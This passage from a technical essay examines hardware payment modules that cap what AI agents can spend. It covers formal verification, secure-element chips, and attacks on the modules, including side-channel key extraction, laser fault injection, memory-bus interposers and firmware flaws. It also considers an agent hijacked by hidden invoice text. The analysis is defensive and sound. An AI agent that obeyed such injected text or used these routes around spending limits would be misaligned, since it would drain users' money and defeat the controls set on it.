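2. When a request for m euros arrives, the module approves it only if m is positive and S + m ≤ B. It then raises S to S + m, so S is still no larger than B.
3. The module signs only after it has saved the new S. P therefore rises by m after S has already done so, and P is still no larger than S.
4. If the power fails between the two steps, S has gone up and P hasn't. The user loses some of the day's allowance but no money.
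5. A refused request changes neither number.

The claim therefore holds after any number of requests. Most of the work is proving that the real program, running on the real processor, behaves like these five steps.

For years, the best-known example of formally verified software mainly showed how expensive verification was. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved that a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C matched its specification. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools and methods. At 100,000 euros per person-year, that would be two million euros, or 200 euros per module if the maker sells 10,000 and 2 euros if it sells a million.

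Later work came much closer to the module. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) introduced Knox, which is unrelated to the 2026 KNOX server system described earlier. Knox compares a short specification with the signals on the device's wires at every tick of its clock. The proof shows that the device does what the specification requires and that the signals and their timing reveal nothing beyond the specified answers. A program that took slightly longer for some keys than for others would fail verification. The researchers used Knox to verify three simple devices, including one that generates one-time login codes.

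Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs, Kaashoek and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to signatures with a system called Parfait. They divided the proof into layers between the specification and the circuit and proved each layer separately, rather than comparing the two in one step. One device they verified, which signs certificates with ECDSA, has 2,300 lines of software, 13,500 lines of hardware description and a 40-line specification.

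That device uses the Ibex processor design, as do TROPIC01, OpenTitan and, in modified form, ICENI. The proof doesn't apply to those chips, because they add memory, security features and connections that it doesn't cover. But it shows that researchers can verify a complete signing device on a suitable processor. A payment module would add the parser, the rules, the clock and the display. The rules are probably the easiest of these to verify, since they consist of a few comparisons and additions.

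AI is also reducing the work of writing proofs. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about real software, although someone may have to fix bugs in the code first. Because a separate program checks the proofs, a module's maker wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote them.

Many such proofs establish less than a spending limit requires. A proof might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The size limit would matter little for a payment module, which can reject any request longer than, say, 256 bytes. But a program without memory errors can still compare the payment with the wrong limit, so the maker would also need a proof that the program enforces the spending rule.

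The open chips have relied mainly on testing so far. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan every night and cover over 90% of the design's code and functions. Those figures are high for a chip, but a test can execute a line of code without trying an input that makes it fail.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows only that the module meets its specification. If the specification limits only the day's total, a verified module will let the agent pay a stranger 500 euros every day. It will also let the agent pay the inflated invoice of 480 euros. People have to read the specification and decide whether it is what they want, which is much easier for 40 lines than for 2,300.

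A proof also depends on assumptions about everything below the level it covers. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written code were correct. Parfait needs fewer assumptions because it covers the circuit and uses a verified compiler, but it still treats the circuit as a set of ideal switches. An attacker who disturbs the power supply can make a switch malfunction, and power consumption can reveal information even when the timing doesn't.

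The manufactured chip may also differ from the design in the proof. Huang had the Baochip packaged so people can inspect the silicon with infrared light and a modified camera, without destroying it. He publishes the design of every part that computes on data, but the internal data bus, part of the USB connection and the analogue circuits are closed. Tropic Square keeps some analogue parts and the physical layout of TROPIC01 secret because of agreements with its suppliers.

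### What exists and what is missing

| Part of the module | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A key in a tamper-resistant chip | Exists |
| A screen and button beyond the host's control | Exists in hardware wallets |
| Spending limits enforced on the user's device | Exists for bitcoin |
| The same limits for bank payments | New firmware, and a bank that checks the signatures |
| Proof that the program enforces the limits | New proofs for existing processor designs |
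| Hardware memory protection, tamper resistance and quantum-resistant signatures in one open chip | New silicon |
| A fresh signature on every web request | A much faster signing chip |

The quickest way to build a module would be to write new firmware for a hardware wallet. Coldcard already checks limits on the device, and Tropic Square says Trezor's Safe 7 contains TROPIC01. Developers would have to replace the code that reads cryptocurrency transactions with a parser for bank payments and add a way to measure 24 hours. They would also need the wallet maker's cooperation if the device runs only firmware that the maker has signed.

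A team that wanted to start from an open chip could use the Baochip once it is available again. A board with the chip on it costs about nine dollars, and most of the money would go on the program, the proofs and certification.

Certification may favour closed chips. Huang argues that evaluators give open designs lower scores because a public design makes flaws easier to find and exploit. But lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) describes OpenTitan as including certified designs, so certification doesn't rule out open chips.

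The second OpenTitan chip is the main candidate for the row that needs new silicon. Its draft data sheet describes a chip that combines CHERIoT's memory protection with faster circuits for signatures that should resist future quantum computers. These signatures need larger keys and more computation than today's elliptic-curve signatures. If banks adopted them, a module that supports only elliptic-curve signatures would eventually need replacing. But lowRISC expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027, and manufacturing will take more time.

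The software on the bank's side is no further along. Ganesan plans to build his authenticator first for Linux computers with a TPM, Macs with a Secure Enclave and one kind of protected cloud machine. These versions would run the rule checks on the host, but a bank could use them to test mandates and signed payments before anyone sells a separate module.

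## How the module itself can be attacked

An attacker who copies the module's key can sign orders outside the module, where the 500 euro limit doesn't apply. If an attacker instead takes over the module's program, the key stays in the chip, but the module signs whatever the attacker wants.

The table lists the main routes to either result. A hijacked agent here means one that follows the white text in an invoice.

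| Route | Access the attacker needs | Could a remote attacker use it? | Could a hijacked agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request or other firmware flaw | The data link | Yes, through malware on the host | Yes, if it can run code |
| Timing of the module's answers | The data link | Sometimes | Possibly, if it can run code |
| Power or electromagnetic side channel | The module, for minutes or hours | No | No |
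| Fault injection | The module, usually opened | No | No |
| Tap on the memory bus | The circuit board | No | No |
| Malicious update | The maker's signing key | Yes | Only to install an old, flawed version |
| Tampering in the supply chain | The module before delivery | No | Only by ordering from a dishonest shop |
| Dishonest maker | The design or the factory | Only by breaking into the maker | No |

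Most published attacks are physical, but remote attacks are more dangerous because a thief has to steal modules one at a time.

### Malformed requests and firmware flaws

Malware on the host can send the module any bytes. Suppose the module's parser reserves 34 bytes for an account number and doesn't check the length. A longer input would overwrite the neighbouring memory, which might hold the daily limit or the address of the next instruction to run. An agent usually has less control over the bytes sent, because the software around it builds the request. But an agent that can run shell commands can send the same bytes as malware.

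The module's rule checker most closely resembles trusted applications, the small programs that run in the secure mode of a phone's processor. Both guard secrets and take requests from an operating system they can't trust. Fan, Chang and Shie warn in *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing* (2025) that memory errors in trusted applications can leak the data they protect. Testers can see a program's responses on a real phone but not its memory, so Fan and colleagues built an emulator that runs Qualcomm's trusted applications on an ordinary computer. They report that fuzzing the applications there, by feeding them large numbers of random or malformed inputs, exposes real flaws. They have published the emulator, so attackers and phone makers can both use it.

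AI models have become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and they could speed up the search for flaws in trusted applications too. Fan and colleagues used conventional fuzzing, so their results don't show how much AI would help. A module's maker has the source code and can search it before selling the module, but attackers can keep searching for as long as people use the module, with better tools every year. AI helps attackers less with physical attacks, because someone still has to get hold of the module and attach a probe.

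Simple logic errors can be as harmful as memory errors. In March 2026, Ledger's security team, the Donjon, disclosed a flaw in Android phones with MediaTek processors. It let an attacker extract the phone's PIN and the secret phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets in about 45 seconds, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026). CIRCL's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) attributes the flaw to a logic error in the preloader, a program that runs before Android, and says the attacker needs physical access. Ledger suggested that the fault lay in Trustonic's software for the secure mode, but Trustonic told Android Authority that the same version had no such problem on other companies' chips. MediaTek (2026) says that phone makers had patches at least two months before it published its March bulletin, and that it knew of no attacks.

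### Side channels

A chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures these variations to work out the key.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted a signing key in this way from a YubiKey 5Ci, which contains an Infineon secure element. To make an ECDSA signature, the chip picks a new secret number k and calculates

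s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, N is a fixed public number and r is a part of the signature that the chip derives from k. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod N

On Infineon's chips, the time needed for the steps in calculating k⁻¹ depended on k. Roche held a small probe near the chip, recorded its signals while it signed, and reconstructed k from them. The attacker needs the opened YubiKey for only a few minutes. The analysis took about 24 hours, and Roche expects that more engineering would bring it under one hour. In an attack on Google's Titan security key that his company published in 2021, the attacker needed the device for about ten hours.

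The basic equipment cost about 10,000 euros. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about 30,000 euros, but he is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security firm NCC Group's attempt to repeat the work in two weeks with a home-made probe. The team captured the right signal but ran out of time before recovering a key.

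A payment module with the same flaw would be easier to attack than a YubiKey, because it signs routine payments without a touch. A thief could connect it to a laptop and request a one-cent payment to a supplier on the list. A limit on the number of payments would hardly help, since the attack needs only a few signatures. If the thief then returned the module, the user would have no reason to cancel the key. Roche's team opened a new YubiKey in a few minutes without breaking it, but did not study how to reseal one convincingly.

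Roche calls two earlier flaws in security chips the most important of recent years, and attackers could sometimes exploit them without having the device. ROCA, from 2017, let attackers calculate some RSA private keys from the public keys alone, because Infineon's software had chosen prime numbers with a recognisable structure. TPM-Fail, from 2020, let attackers recover keys by measuring how long TPMs took to sign, which worked over a network in one test. Proofs like those for Knox and Parfait can rule out such timing leaks.

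### Fault injection

In a fault injection attack, an attacker disturbs a chip at the right moment so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. In a payment module, the obvious target is the check that compares the day's total with the limit.

Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on a rival's hardware wallet. Tangem's wallets are shaped like bank cards and sold in sets of two or three that share a key. A user who forgets the password can reset it with two cards from the same set. The firmware has to check whether a card is in this recovery state before it accepts a new password without the old one. The Donjon made the chip skip the check with a single laser pulse, so one stolen card was enough to take all the money. Turning off the recovery feature didn't help, because the code for the check was still there.

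The chip seemed to record each disturbance it detected, and after about 256 of them the test cards stopped working permanently. The Donjon mostly avoided this by cutting the power before the chip could finish writing the record. Its laboratory cost about 250,000 dollars, and finding the right spot on the chip took a long time. After that, attacking each card took about two hours and worked every time in the team's tests. The attack leaves visible damage, so the attacker can't return the card unnoticed.

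In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Tangem's spokesman, Nilov, replies that nobody is known to have lost money to a laser attack on a hardware wallet. That is a fair point about past thefts, but the cost per victim falls with every stolen card. If each stolen payment module gave access to 20,000 euros, about a dozen would pay for the laboratory. The bank can remove most of this incentive by also enforcing the user's limits, since its check still applies after someone extracts the key.

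Ordinary phone processors are much easier targets. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on an opened phone, in which electromagnetic pulses disturbed the MediaTek Dimensity 7300 processor as it started. Between 0.1% and 1% of the pulses worked. At about one try a second, an attacker would need 2 to 17 minutes on average to gain full control of the processor. Updates can't fix this flaw, which is separate from the one Ledger disclosed in March 2026, because the vulnerable code is part of the silicon. MediaTek replied that such attacks are out of scope for a consumer chip not designed for finance. A user whose phone serves as the module should therefore cancel its payment key as soon as the phone goes missing.

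The Donjon recommends checking a sensitive condition at several separate points, so an attacker has to inject several faults. It also advises against storing yes and no as 1 and 0, because a single changed bit turns one into the other. Two long patterns that differ in many bits are safer. These measures make an attack harder but may not be enough. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes how the Donjon broke one Microchip chip with a single laser fault in 2020 and its successor with a double fault in 2021. Microchip added countermeasures in the next revision, but Hériveaux found three vulnerabilities in other commands. Microchip had changed only the built-in program, but the weakness was in the memory hardware.

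### Taps on the memory bus

Large processors keep most of their data in separate memory chips. Someone with access to the circuit board can insert an interposer, a small board between the processor and the memory. Trusted execution environments in servers encrypt this data, but researchers broke the protection in 2025.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars. Earlier work had put the cost at about 170,000 dollars. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could build a dictionary of scrambled values and recognise them later. They also had to modify the server's operating system. From a fully updated machine, they extracted the key used to vouch for Intel's protected environments, which let them sign false attestations for any computer.

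A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a different interposer for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, works on Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. According to KU Leuven, an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff have. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that Battering RAM applies to an older generation of its server processors, while the TEE.fail attack extends to newer ones. Intel treats both attacks as out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

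These attacks matter for agents that run in the cloud, but they don't work on a secure element that keeps all its memory on the chip. An operator with a stolen Intel key could claim AL3, the highest level on Ganesan's scale, for an agent running without protection. Forough and colleagues explain that attestation lets a verifier check a machine's patch level, but that check wouldn't have helped because the machine was up to date. Some services have responded by also checking that a server is in a trusted data centre. The KNOX system, which runs on TDX, would need the same precaution.

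### What a certificate covers

Makers of secure elements usually advertise a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The maker specifies the exact product version and the protections it claims. An independent laboratory then tests those claims, and a public body such as Germany's BSI issues the certificate.

The EAL (evaluation assurance level) runs from 1 to 7 and describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, the documents and the tests. A plus sign, as in EAL6+, means the evaluation included some requirements beyond that level. A separate grade, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and describes how capable the laboratory assumed an attacker to be. For a module that someone could steal, AVA_VAN is more informative than the EAL.

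Roche estimates that the flaw behind EUCLEAK went undetected in Infineon's chips for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, at the high levels of AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and 5 for the other chips. So a certificate shows that skilled people looked for a usable weakness and didn't find one, but one may still exist. Roche saw the same leak in the OPTIGA Trust M, one of the chips a module's designer might consider, though he did not carry out the full attack on it. Infineon told him in July 2024 that it had a working patch.

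A chip's certificate also doesn't cover code that another company adds. Tangem's card uses a Samsung chip with an EAL6+ certificate, but the check that the laser bypassed was in Tangem's own code. The Hacker News (2026) makes this point, and adds that the attack needed such an expensive laboratory because the chip is hardened. In a payment module, the parser, the rules and the counters would all be added code, so a buyer would need a certificate for the complete device.

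### Closed chips and open designs

The makers of most chips with high grades publish neither the circuit design nor the program, and often share the manuals only under a confidentiality agreement.

Supporters of closed chips can point out how hard they are to break. The Donjon had no documentation for Samsung's chip and couldn't read Tangem's firmware, so it had to search the silicon with almost nothing to show it where to look. Roche's project spread over two years, and he made progress only after finding a card with a similar Infineon chip that let him load his own keys and compare the signals. By contrast, in 2020 Kraken Security Labs extracted keys from Trezor wallets, which had open firmware but stored the keys in an ordinary microcontroller.

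Supporters of open designs answer that secrecy also keeps out people who would report a flaw. Few people outside Infineon and the evaluation laboratories read its library, and none of its readers noticed the problem. Users of a closed chip also cannot check that it has no back door.

But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot such a flaw. Infineon used a version of the extended Euclidean algorithm to calculate k⁻¹. Roche quotes an earlier paper noting that LibreSSL, an open-source library, used this algorithm as a protected method. That paper considered the algorithm safe because nobody had published an attack on it.

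Published code lets outsiders check what the module is supposed to do, while physical hardening makes it difficult to force the chip to do something else. A payment module needs both, for example open firmware on a chip that a laboratory has tested with laser attacks. If only one is available, hardening matters more for a module carried in a pocket, and open code for one kept in a locked drawer at home.

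### Tampering before delivery and dishonest makers

Someone who handles a module before the user does could replace it with a fake or add a hidden part. Attestation exposes a fake because it lacks the maker's certificate, but only if the software that checks the certificate works. The Donjon found a way around this check in Tangem's Android app, a flaw that Tangem could patch. Attestation also can't detect a component added to a genuine module, such as one that records the PIN or lets an attacker press the button by radio. Buying directly from the maker and checking whether the module has been opened reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

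A dishonest maker could learn the private key from the module's signatures, without the module sending the key anywhere. Anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key using the formulas above. A maker could program the module to choose each k by a secret method that only the maker can repeat. Every signature would be valid and look random, but the maker could calculate the key from any one of them. Some bitcoin wallets prevent this by letting the computer contribute to the choice of k and then check that the device used its contribution. A module could do the same, so that the maker would have to corrupt the user's computer as well.

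### Proving that a key exists only in hardware

A bank might want proof that no copy of the key exists outside the module. For that, the chip must have generated the key itself and be unable to release it, and the code that handles the key must be public so that anyone can confirm it has no hidden way to export the key. Ordinary attestation covers the first condition but relies on the maker's word for the second. In spring 2026, no consumer hardware wallet met all three conditions in a way that outsiders could verify.

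A guarantee that keys are "not exportable" may mean only that they can't leave the module in readable form. Yubico's YubiHSM, a module for companies, can export keys in encrypted form for backup, for example. In 2023, Ledger introduced an optional service that splits up a copy of the wallet's secret phrase and sends it off the device. A firmware update made this possible, which showed users that the firmware, rather than the hardware, had been keeping the phrase inside.

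There are several proposals for stronger evidence:

- A protected environment runs published code, and its attestation ties the new key to a hash of that code. This is the most mature method, but TEE.fail shows how someone could forge the evidence.
- Several modules from different makers each generate one share of the key and sign together, so that no single maker can copy it. The user needs more devices.
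- A secure element produces a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that it followed a published method to create the key without revealing the key. Nobody has yet made this practical on such a chip.

All three still depend on a claim about the physical device. Mathematics can show that a chip calculated a key correctly, but it can't rule out a second wire carrying away a copy of it. EUCLEAK also extracted keys from chips that would never have released them.

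### Loss, backup and recovery

Tangem's recovery feature created the code path that the laser attack used. Any method that lets an owner back in without the password is also a target for thieves.

Guessing the PIN is simpler. In Ledger's *The Vulnerability Exposing Tangem Cards to Brute-Force Attacks* (2025), the Donjon reports that it bypassed the delay that follows a wrong password, again by interrupting the card's power, and could try about 2.5 passwords a second. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 67 minutes, while guessing a random password of eight letters and digits could take almost three million years. Tangem replies in *Rumor vs. Reality* that the attack would destroy the chip before it succeeded. A module can defend itself by counting each attempt before it checks the PIN, just as it raises the daily total before it signs, and by resetting the count only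 after a correct PIN.

Nilov argues that lost access is as much a security failure as theft. He cites River Financial's estimate that owners have lost more than 1.6 million bitcoin by mismanaging their own storage. He gives the same reason for not erasing keys whenever the chip detects a disturbance. Most Tangem users have no written backup, so erasing keys after a false alarm could permanently lock them out of their funds.

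A payment module can erase its key after a few alarms, because losing the key doesn't lose the money. The user can cancel the key at the bank and register a new module, so the module needs no backup of the key. The user could also register a spare module with its own key in advance, provided the bank counts spending on both together.

An attacker who can't break the module could target the bank's procedure for replacing it. If the bank accepts a new key after a click on an emailed link, the attacker could instruct the agent to click the link, then register a key held in ordinary software and ignore every limit. The bank should instead require the old module's approval or an identity check that the agent can't complete, and wait a few days before activating the new key.

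### Updating the firmware or freezing it

A maker that can fix its modules through firmware updates can also use an update to sabotage them. Tangem's *How Supply Chain Attacks Bypass the Secure Element* argues that users of updatable wallets have to trust the maker's staff, its build systems and any government that could force it to deliver altered firmware. Nobody can change the firmware on Tangem's cards after they leave the factory. The company presents this as an advantage, but it also means that neither the laser flaw nor the password-guessing flaw can be fixed in existing cards.

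YubiKeys have the same limitation. Yubico removed the EUCLEAK flaw in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners of older keys can't install it and have to buy a new key.

Whether it is safer to freeze the firmware or allow updates depends mainly on the parser. Malware could use a flaw in the parser against every module at once, and if the firmware were frozen, replacing them all might take months. But a malicious update could also take over every module within days. Fixing flaws that require a laser or a probe would not justify that risk, because they expose one stolen module at a time, and a bank can cancel its key. A maker that has proved its parser correct could therefore reasonably freeze the firmware, but until then updates are probably worth the risk.

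The module should install a firmware update only after the user enters the PIN and presses the button, so that neither malware nor the agent can start one alone. It should refuse versions older than its current one, because an old version can be genuine and still contain a known flaw. It could also require a second signature from an independent auditor. The module could erase its keys during each update and make the user register new ones with the bank. The bank could then check the attested firmware version before accepting the new keys. However, users may put off installing updates if they have to repeat the registration every time.
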